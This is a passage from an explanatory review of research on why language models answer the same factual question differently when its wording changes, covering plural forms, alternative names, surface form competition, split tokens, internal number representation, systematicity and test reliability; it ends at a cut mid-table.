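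| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When the question used the standard name, the total count predicted accuracy, and the count for the exact name added almost nothing. When it used an alternative name, both counts helped predict it. A model is thus more likely to correctly answer a question about Edson Arantes do Nascimento if its training text often mentions Pelé, and more likely still if the text also uses the longer name often. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's memory for facts depends partly on the name used.

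The results for OLMo 2 and Pythia don't establish a general rule about whether larger models depend less on the exact name. In OLMo 2, the correlation with the exact name's count rose with size for alternative names, and the correlation with the total count fell. In Pythia, the correlation with the total count rose from 0.091 in the smallest model to 0.146 in the largest.

All the correlations are small, and even the total count explains less than 5% of the variation in Pythia-12B's accuracy. The counts also contain errors, because the program can miss a mention or link it to the wrong subject. The program could have particular trouble with rare names, which would make the exact name seem less important than it is. As with the Wikipedia counts for BERT, these correlations don't show that frequency is the cause.

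The order of two names can also affect whether a model accepts a fact. Ai2, the institute that developed OLMo, describes an experiment that Yuan He led at Oxford on facts that hold in both directions, such as two towns bordering each other. The researchers counted how often the names occurred in OLMo's training text. According to Ai2, models accepted a sentence more readily when a common name came before a rare one than when the order was reversed. The difference largely disappeared when both names were common.

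### Agreement as a sign of confidence

If wording can change a model's answer, asking the same question in several ways might show which answers to trust. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, using 7,731 facts from BEAR, a collection built by Wiland and colleagues. They wrote each fact in five ways and had every model choose from a fixed list of answers.

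The aim was a confidence score that matches how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The researchers compared several scores, including these three:

- **One wording:** the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the others on the list.
- **Simple agreement:** the share of the five wordings that lead to the chosen answer.
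- **Average confidence:** the sum of the probabilities from the wordings that lead to the chosen answer, divided by five.

If $\hat{y}$ is the chosen answer and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer $\hat{y}_i$ to wording $i$, the average confidence is

$$C_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}]\, c_i$$

Suppose a model answers "Iran" to all five wordings, each time with a probability of 0.35. Simple agreement is 1, which suggests certainty, but the average confidence is only 0.35. If two of the wordings led to another answer, the average for "Iran" would fall to 0.21.

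They evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Brier score | One wording | Simple agreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
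| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| BERT-large | 0.373 | 0.310 | 0.196 |

Average confidence had the lowest Brier score for every model listed. Simple agreement was only a little better than a single wording for the larger models, and worse for some small ones. Models can be consistently wrong. In ParaRel, BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different wordings.

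BERT-large's Brier score of 0.196 is worse than it would get by giving every answer the same confidence. The model was right about 19% of the time, so a confidence of 0.19 for every answer, regardless of wording, would score about 0.16. Gemma 7B was right 62% of the time, and the same approach would score about 0.23, far worse than the 0.083 from average confidence. Average confidence therefore seems useful only with the stronger models.

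The researchers' way of choosing the final answer may have made the method look better than it is. When the wordings led to different answers, they kept the one with the lowest confidence, whereas most users would take the most common one. An answer chosen this way is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong answer with low confidence hardly raises the Brier score.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers can use average confidence to set the doubtful ones aside. With Gemma 7B, Kissling and colleagues rejected every answer with an average confidence below 0.1, which removed less than 30% of the answers and raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points. This method requires five questions instead of one. A quicker check uses a single wording and takes the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gap matched the model's actual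 accuracy slightly better than average confidence did, but its Brier score was higher (0.126), so it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Both checks need a list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities, which chatbot users seldom have. Users can still ask a question in several ways and look up the answer if it changes, but agreement alone is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

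## Why accuracy falls when only the form changes

BERT's switch from "vehicle" after "A car is a ___" to "trees" after "Cars are ___" could have at least five causes, and each predicts a different pattern of errors:

- The plural sentence may be an ambiguous question, since "Cars are ___" also invites "expensive" or "parked". Wrong answers should then mostly be sensible continuations, and accuracy should recover when the wording calls for a category.
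- Some answer words may be probable whatever the question is. The same few wrong words should then turn up for cars, robins and hammers alike.
- The model may receive or produce the plural in several tokens. The loss should then fall on words that split and spare words that stay whole in both forms.
- The training text may contain one form of a statement far more often than the other. Accuracy should then follow the counts, and the plural should do better wherever it is more common.
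- The model may store what it learned about "robin" separately from what it learned about "robins". A fact learned in one form should then be hard to retrieve in the other, even if the question is clear, the words are whole and both forms are equally common.

The last two causes are hard to distinguish because uneven exposure to the singular and plural lowers accuracy mainly when a model stores the two forms at least partly separately. If it stored information about robins once for both forms, the rarity of the plural would matter little.

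### Answers that compete for probability

Ambiguity matters, but BERT's accuracy also fell in the plural when it could choose only among the nine category words. One reason may be that these words don't start out equally probable.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. They call this surface form competition because different strings for one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. GPT-3, a causal model from 2020, picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

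In the same way, "vehicles" may lose probability to "machines" or "automobiles". It may also simply be a less common word than "trees". Holtzman and colleagues correct for both problems by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ a possible answer. The neutral prompt is usually just the end of the real one. For "Cars are ___", it could be "They are ___". With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

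| Answer | After "Cars are" | After "They are" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 1 |
| vehicles | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 15 |
| fish | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.8 |

"Trees" has the highest probability, but it is just as probable when the sentence doesn't mention cars. The word "cars" makes "vehicles" 15 times as probable, so "vehicles" ranks first when words are ranked by the ratio of their probability with "cars" to their probability without it.

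The logarithm of the ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and it is symmetric:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

Ranking answers by the ratio should therefore give the same order as ranking them by how probable each makes the question. The model then scores the same string every time, so the answers no longer compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by putting the answer first. When GPT-3 scored explanations for why a bar closed, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. When the time came first and GPT-3 scored "the bar closed", the log probability was about −12 with either time.

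The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense. For every model size, it gave the best or tied-best score on more than 60% of the test sets. But it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in that set are stock phrases, so their high probability had helped the model choose them. The correction could also lower accuracy on a test of hypernyms if the right answers are usually common category words.

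The correction changes only the measurement, so the model in the example would still continue "Cars are" with "trees" more often than "vehicles". If the ratio closed the gap between singular and plural, that would mean the plural noun had raised the probability of the right category all along, but not enough to overtake more common words. BERT's results can't be predicted from GPT-3's, and a related correction that Guerin and Chemla tried on BERT raised some scores and lowered others.

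### When competition can't matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a limit on the damage that competing strings can do. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that option would reach just 0.45, so the model's choice would stand. In general, competition can't have changed the choice if

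$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

where $L$ is the list of options, $\hat{y}$ is the most probable one and $y_2$ the runner-up. In the invented example about cars, the three answers together have a probability of 0.009, which leaves 0.991 for everything else, and the top two differ by only 0.001. Competition could easily have decided that result.

A simple remedy is to show the model the answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models, including versions of GPT-3. On a broad set of exam questions, listing the options without the question raised the share of probability the models gave them from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that share by only about three more points, but raised accuracy by 12 points. When models trained to follow instructions saw the options and two worked examples, competition between wordings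 could have affected at most 5% of their predictions.

Accuracy didn't always rise when the options became more probable. Two models without instruction training were most accurate when the prompt left out the options. The ratio correction helped every model when the options were left out, but it usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models when the prompt included the options.

Listing the nine categories in the prompt is a practical way to separate the causes in a current chatbot. If the chatbot still does worse on "robins" than on "robin", competition from unlisted words is unlikely to be the reason, and the ratio correction would probably not help.

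### Scoring answers of several tokens

Hanna and Mareček used only singular prompts because some plurals are split into several tokens. This is a serious problem for an open-vocabulary test, because the model may be unable to give the right answer. But split plurals probably explain little of the fall that Ravichander and colleagues measured. In their printed examples, BERT ranked seven of the nine plural categories, including "vehicles", "insects" and "buildings", among its top three predictions, so it could evidently produce these words.

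It is hard to predict from grammar which words will be split. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Researchers can avoid split words by testing only words that stay whole, as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) did in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They kept only pairs whose singular and plural were both single tokens, which left 367 verbs and 1,700 nouns. But common words are more likely to stay whole, so a test restricted to them leaves out many of the rare nouns on which BERT did badly.

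Otherwise, researchers have to combine the probabilities of the pieces. The usual choices are to add up their logarithms or to take the average per token. Suppose a model splits "marsupials" into three tokens, and the last two are easy to guess once the first is there. The probabilities are again invented:

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroos are trees | 0.004 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
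| Kangaroos are marsupials | 0.001, 0.5, 0.9 | −7.7 | −2.6 |
| Cars are vehicles | 0.003 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Cars are marsupials | 0.00001, 0.5, 0.9 | −12.3 | −4.1 |

Summing the token log-probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Here it selects "trees" as the category for kangaroos. Averaging them corrects that mistake but favours long answers with predictable endings. It selects "marsupials" for cars, because the word's two easily predicted final tokens raise its average even though the word barely fits.

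The ratio correction would get both right if "marsupials" started with a probability of 0.00001 after "They are". The later pieces of the word are about equally predictable in both prompts, so they cancel out, leaving a ratio of about 100 for kangaroos and 1 for cars. For rare words, however, the correction divides by very small probabilities, which models estimate poorly. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it also penalises an answer that is right for many different questions.

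Despite its bias, the average often works well. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens roughly indicates how rare a phrase is, so dividing by it has some of the same effect as the ratio.

Masked models also give split words scores that are too high when a researcher hides one piece at a time, because the visible pieces of a word like "marsupials" make the hidden one easy to predict. Wiland and colleagues avoid most of this problem by hiding the later pieces as well.

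### Split words in the question

The noun in the question can also be split into more than one token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models combine the pieces of such words. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split each in two, and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions near the end of its processing. The model predicted the same next token for both versions 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the most similar vectors, but only 24% of the time among the fifth with the least similar.

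Splitting a word at its grammatical ending doesn't necessarily help. Llama handled "advanced" well when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", but when it was split into "advance" and "d", Llama predicted "raft" next, as if the "d" had started a new word. A plural that splits into a noun and an "s" could go wrong in the same way. The experiment probably exaggerates this risk, because its splits were artificial, whereas a model is trained on its normal splits of rare plurals.

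Busigin and Pinter also found that Llama combines a word's pieces in one of its earliest layers, where attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last and the next component merges the two. Copying the attention output from a successful split into a failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. A simple classifier could predict from these early layers whether the model would reconstruct a word. Researchers could use such a classifier to check whether the nouns that a model gets wrong only in the plural are also the ones it fails to reconstruct.

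### How models represent number

A model could represent "robin" and "robins" as one meaning with a mark for number, or as two separate words that behave alike. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on the vectors of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, a linear classifier could identify a word's inflection, such as singular or plural, with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. It did much worse with randomly assigned labels, so it wasn't simply memorising words.

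Another classifier predicted the base form of each word, such as "walk" for "walked". Its accuracy was 80% to 100% in the early layers and then declined, most sharply in BERT and similar models. But it was almost as accurate when each word form had a random label. It could have learned the label "robin" separately for "robin" and "robins", so its high accuracy doesn't prove that the two forms share a meaning in the model.

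*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) provides better evidence that they do. Llama 2 7B has some attention components that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues used the weights of these components to filter the model's vectors, producing one version that mostly kept meaning and another that mostly kept spelling. They then tested whether adding the difference between the vectors for "cow" and "cows" to the vector for another singular noun gives its plural. This worked for nouns in both versions, but for verbs, as in "search" and "searches", it worked only in the spelling version, possibly because a verb's ending adds little to its meaning.

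Llama seems to represent a plural noun partly as more than one of the same thing and partly as a different string. Knowledge linked to the meaning should carry over to the plural, but associations with the exact word might not.

*Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (Baayen, 2022) found that in fixed word vectors, the shift from singular to plural depends on the type of thing the noun names. The shifts for fruit words, for example, resemble each other more than they resemble those for other groups, and a method that used a separate average shift for each group predicted plurals better than one that used a single shift for all nouns. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) found that in Polish the shift also varies with grammatical case. If something similar holds inside language models, facts may carry over from singular to plural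 more easily for some categories than for others, and an overall score would hide this difference.

### Plural as a mark on the noun

In a November 2026 study, Solinsky and Pakhomov examined grammatical number in more detail. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's vectors as short lists of features from a large inventory. They looked for features that affect whether a model continues a phrase like "The dogs that the woman sees" with a plural verb such as "are" or a singular one like "is".

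In Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the relevant features in the first layer of word vectors marked the plural. The only singular feature found there was in Llama. The models seem to treat the singular as the default and add something to a noun to make it plural.

To test this, they set a feature in a plural sentence to the value it had in the matching singular sentence, and the other way round. The table shows how far changing each model's strongest feature moved its choice of verb, where 100% would be the whole distance between the two sentences:

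| Model | Plural sentence made singular | Singular sentence made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 56% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% |

Removing the plural mark was more effective than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it was more effective in Llama. This asymmetry therefore isn't a general property of language models, even though all three models mainly mark the plural.

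Pythia's plural features also differ in meaning. One is strongest for people ("women", "farmers", "voters"), another for objects ("lamps", "trucks", "wires") and a third for words to do with art, religion and learning ("poems", "saints", "textbooks"). At least in this very small model, the features that mark plurals also depend on the kind of thing the noun names. The two larger models relied on one dominant feature in every type of sentence. That could help larger models carry facts over between forms, but the experiment tested only the choice of verb, and a model can choose "are" after "robins" without retrieving the fact that robins are birds.

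The two abilities may depend on different parts of a model. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models. When they disrupted the neurons for a language task such as number agreement, accuracy fell by an average of 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. They didn't test kind-of relations, so it is unclear which group of neurons knowledge of those relations depends on.

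### Information that belongs to one form

A model can have a shared representation of a word and still keep something extra for each of its forms. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this by splitting a model's average vector for word $i$ in grammatical class $c$ into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The overall average is $\mu$, the word contributes $\alpha$, and the class contributes $\beta$. The remainder, $\gamma$, is specific to the combination of word and class. For grammatical number, $\alpha$ would represent the word "robin" in either form, $\beta$ plurals in general, and $\gamma$ whatever is specific to "robins". If $\gamma$ were zero, pluralizing would change every noun's vector in the same way.

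In six pretrained language models, $\gamma$ was always present and grew from layer to layer. Houghton and colleagues studied parts of speech ("walk" as a noun or a verb) and grammatical roles, but not singular and plural forms, so the size of $\gamma$ for plurals is unknown.

They also trained small networks on artificial languages with controlled amounts of this peculiar information. Every word appeared 24 times in every class, so exposure was even. Networks with a nonlinear layer often developed a small $\gamma$ even when the language had no such information. It was clearly above zero in 45% of the runs, against 5% expected by chance, but it typically made up only about 0.6% of the measured representation in the widest networks. Separate storage can therefore arise without uneven exposure or any irregularity to learn. An effect that small would hardly explain a fall of 23 points, though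 it could be larger in real text, where words and forms are distributed very unevenly.

### Training on varied wordings

If a model's knowledge is tied to the form in which it learned a fact, training it on several forms should help. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to give consistent answers across wordings, and the number of facts it got right in every wording rose only modestly.

The paraphrase training used different relations from those in the test, so it didn't show BERT the tested facts in new wordings. It must have improved BERT's use of facts it had already learned, which suggests that part of the original failure was in retrieval. But even afterwards, BERT still got two thirds of the facts wrong in at least one wording.

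The reversal curse shows how strongly a causal model's recall of a fact can depend on the form in which it learned that fact. However, reversing a sentence is a bigger change than making it plural, and it also swaps which part of the fact the model is given and which part it must predict.

Researchers could test the effect of singular and plural directly by training a model on facts about invented animals. Some animals would appear only in singular sentences ("A dax is a bird"), some only in plural ones ("Blickets are fish"), and the rest equally in both, with the same total number of sentences for each animal. If the model answered plural questions about daxes as well as it did about the mixed group, it would be storing the fact in a form that doesn't depend on singular or plural. If it answered plural questions well only for animals it had seen in the plural, it would be storing the two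 forms separately. If it carried facts from one form to the other only after seeing enough animals in both, it would have learned from examples that the forms are equivalent. Testing a wording that never occurs in training, such as "Daxes belong to the ___ family", would show whether training on both forms also helps with new wordings.

### Comparing the causes

Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation for BERT's drop in accuracy on plurals, because changing the sentence recovered most of the loss. The high probability of words like "fish" and "trees" is a plausible cause of some of the rest. Split tokens may also lower accuracy on rare nouns. The evidence for separate storage comes mainly from other changes of form, such as different names and reversed sentences. Neither those results nor BERT's clearly distinguish separate storage from uneven exposure.

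| Cause | Findings it explains | Findings it doesn't explain | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | With any word allowed, BERT was right in both numbers for 4.5% of nouns with "is/are" and 46.0% with "such as" | The 18.5-point fall with only nine category words allowed | Ask "What kind of animal is a robin?" and "What kind of animal are robins?" with the same list of options |
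| Answer words that are always probable | "Fish" was in BERT's top three for four of six plural prompts | Answers that change with a person's name, although the possible answers stay equally common | Rescore the 576 nouns with the ratio correction |
| Split tokens | Llama 2's predictions often changed when it failed to rejoin a split word | BERT's failure on "aircraft", which is the same in both forms | Compare plurals that split with equally rare plurals that don't |
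| Uneven exposure | BERT did better on pairs that Wikipedia states as "X is a Y" | RoBERTa named properties better in the singular, although "apples are red" is more common than "an apple is red" | Train models on text with controlled numbers of singular and plural sentences |
| Separate storage | The reversal curse, and facts that a model recalls under only one name | BERT's best plural score (73.3%) almost equalled its best singular score (73.8%) | Teach invented facts in one number and test them in the other |

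## What a fall in accuracy says about knowledge

If a model completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird" but fails on "Robins are ___", the case against its knowledge of robins has three steps:

1. A model with systematic knowledge of what robins are would name the category in both the singular and the plural.
2. This model names it in only one of them.
3. Its success there therefore doesn't show systematic knowledge.

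The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a critic has to dispute one of them. It is also a weaker claim than "the model doesn't know that robins are birds".

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) explain in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* that both sentences require the same knowledge of their words and of how English combines them. They use the term "systematicity" to mean that words contribute the same meaning to every sentence they appear in. Grammatical elements such as "all", "not" and the plural "-s" vary especially little in meaning. Someone who knows what "robin" and "bird" mean, and what "-s" does, knows enough to accept "Robins are birds".

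A model can be highly accurate without being systematic. Goodwin and colleagues trained small networks to recognise logical relations between sentences in an artificial language, then replaced the nouns and verbs with new ones. A reader who doesn't know the words "Jabberwock" and "flug" can still tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug". Some networks that did very well on new sentences with familiar nouns and verbs treated words like "all" and "some" inconsistently when the nouns and verbs were new.

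### Whether both forms ask the same thing

The first step fails if "Robins are ___" is a different question from "A robin is a ___". Adjectives do fit the plural blank, but Ravichander and colleagues restricted BERT's choices to nine category words, and its accuracy still fell. The difference between the questions therefore explains part of the loss, and researchers can limit its effect by checking their prompts.

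Such checks matter because a faulty pair of prompts can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested models that grade the output of other models. They had to withdraw an earlier version of their test because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every model seem more inconsistent than it was. The new version checks for this error automatically, but the researchers acknowledge that no such check can show that two instructions require the same judgement. They also asked models to confirm that the prompts were equivalent. All the models agreed, but the researchers disregarded the result because the models had consulted the program that generated the prompts.

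People are a better check. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, annotators compared about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed two automatic filters, and judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing. For cloze prompts, researchers would also need to have people fill both gaps and see whether their answers match, because two sentences can mean the same thing and still lead readers to expect different words.

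Comparing probabilities across the two forms is risky for a related reason. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the message a speaker might want to convey and $g$ is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. A sentence can thus be improbable because few people would want to say it. GPT-2 found the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probable than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. In the same way, "Robins are birds" may be less probable than "A robin is a bird" only because people say it less often. A safer comparison stays within one form and sets "Robins are birds" against "Robins are trees".

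### Failure without ignorance

People sometimes give wrong answers about things they know, because they are tired or have misheard the question. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (the knowledge itself) from performance (its use on a particular occasion). If a similar distinction applies to models, a model could have systematic knowledge of robins and still fail on the plural prompt, contrary to the first step.

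In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) propose a way to make this distinction. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities the models gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the models which sentence was better English, or whether a single sentence was good. Other experiments tested word prediction and the plausibility of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

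Comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models also did better when a question showed them both sentences rather than only one. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to questions as performance. A model may fail a question about grammar because it can't report what its own probabilities reflect, so they conclude that such failures don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

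The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. A person who misreads a complicated sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has. Katzir therefore argues that its errors show a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason before answering.

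This defence is hard to apply to BERT. Ravichander and colleagues read both the singular and the plural answers directly from BERT's probabilities, so both belong to what Hu and Levy call competence. A defender would have to say that BERT's knowledge shows in some sentences but not others. That is plausible, since BERT named more categories correctly when the plural noun followed "such as".

Appeals to performance also need a limit, because otherwise no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks knowledge. It is reasonable to ask anyone who makes such an appeal to name an obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a case that meets this standard. GPT-4 gave no definite answer when researchers asked whether a character in a story knew something, but it answered correctly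 when they asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know.

A weaker case comes from *Same Question, Different Answers*, where models rephrased a question several times before answering it. Six of seven models then answered more questions correctly. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer less often. The share of its answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%, so most of its gain may have come from guessing more.

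Anyone who excuses a model's wrong answer as a performance error should be equally willing to discount a right one, which may not reflect knowledge either. Lin reports that Llama 2 70B did better than people and GPT-4 on a test about social blunders, in which the right answer was that a character hadn't known something. But the model turned out to give that answer whatever the story implied.

### Knowledge in degrees

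In the three steps, systematic knowledge is something a model either has or lacks. Goodwin and colleagues describe a scale instead. Programming languages come close to one end, where each symbol always means the same thing. At the other end, a word would mean something unrelated in every sentence. Human languages lie in between, since they have words like "bank", whose meaning changes from sentence to sentence, and words like "all", whose meaning hardly changes.

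If knowledge can be partly systematic, one failure doesn't show that a model lacks it. It is more useful to measure how well a right answer in one form predicts a right answer in the other. For BERT, a correct singular answer raises the chance of a correct plural answer by ten percentage points, from 44% to 54%. This increase is some evidence that the two forms draw on shared knowledge, but it is much smaller than the statement "BERT knows that a robin is a bird" would lead us to expect.

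Differences of degree also complicate comparisons between models. *Same Question, Different Answers* compared accuracy on the original questions with the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. The gap was widest for models of middling accuracy, because very weak models have few right answers to lose and very strong models lose few of theirs.

### A store to search or an agent to trust

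How much inconsistency matters depends on what the model is for. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish an instrumentative perspective from an agentive one. The instrumentative perspective treats a model as a tool for storing facts or extracting them from text. Researchers who take the agentive perspective treat the model as an agent and study its competence, ideally expecting it to reason as people do. Ravichander and colleagues consider systematicity necessary only for the agentive perspective.

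Inconsistency is a problem even for someone who only wants to extract a list of categories from BERT. BERT was right in at least one of the two forms for 75% of the nouns, so a user who always knew which form gave the right answer could score 75%. Without knowing this, the user does best by always choosing the singular, which gives 67.5%.

Luck also raises the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. A model that guessed at random among nine categories, independently for each wording, would be right at least once for 21% of items with two wordings and 69% of items with ten. *Same Question, Different Answers* calls this share the model's maximum capability and treats it as an estimate of latent knowledge. Its questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses should be rarer than with nine categories, but they still inflate the estimate.

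Consistency matters in a tool that many people use in their own words, even if nobody cares whether it understands anything. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if two researchers word the same grading instruction differently and get different verdicts, the model is partly measuring the wording. An agent has to be even more consistent, because its users can't predict in what form it will need a fact.

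### Rewording as a test of reliability

Psychologists use the term parallel-forms reliability for the agreement between two versions of a test that are meant to measure the same thing. Lin applies this idea to language models and treats changes of answer under equivalent wordings as a failure of parallel-forms reliability. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between results when the same test is repeated. BERT gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same sentence, so its test-retest reliability is perfect, but its parallel-forms reliability can still be poor.

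Unreliable measurements put a limit on what a test can show. The correlation between a test and any other measure can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability:

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

In Lin's example, a personality test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an outcome at about 0.63 at most. Established psychological tests usually have a reliability of 0.70 to 0.90.

The paired results give a rough reliability for the BERT test. If each noun scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the singular and plural scores correlate at about 0.29, which would limit the test's correlation with any other measure to 0.54. The comparison with psychological tests is somewhat unfair, because those add up many questions and this one has a single question per form. The plural prompts were also harder, so the correlation couldn't have exceeded 0.62 even if BERT had been right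 in the singular for every noun it got right in the plural.

Psychologists make a test more reliable by making it longer. If $k$ forms all correlate with each other at $r$, the reliability of their average is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.29$, a single prompt gives little information about any one noun, but averaging over ten forms would give a reliability of about 0.80. This is a practical reason to use several sentence patterns.

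A reliable score can still be meaningless. Lin compares such a score to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time.

### How much comes from the scoring

Some of the inconsistency that researchers report comes from how they score answers. If the answer key contains "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts matching words gives it half the credit. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors account for much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies found. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates that differed in instructions and answer format. They first used conventional scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options or extracts an answer by fixed rules. Then they had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each answer matched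 the key.

On a set of science exam questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, which the researchers take as evidence of stability. But at least one template changed the verdict for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions in a graduate-level science set. Rigid matching can't explain these changes, because people graded the answers.

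*Same Question, Different Answers* shows the same contrast. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the most frequent verdict across all wordings counted. Yet the two verdicts differed for 23% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. Among the rest, as many answers must have become correct as stopped being correct. GPT-4.1's verdicts were steadier, differing for 9% of the questions, while its accuracy changed by 1.2 points.

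In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Most of the changes were from right to wrong, but some were from wrong to right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found the same average accuracy, 0.54, on two rewordings of its questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the rewordings were equivalent, but models could have got different questions right on each.

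Using a model as the grader may also bring in a new source of inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 models pairs of equivalent grading instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged, and subtracted the agreement between the repetitions from the agreement between the wordings. The repetition matters a great deal, as two models that rated the coherence of summaries illustrate:

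| Same rating given (%) | Instruction reworded | Instruction repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
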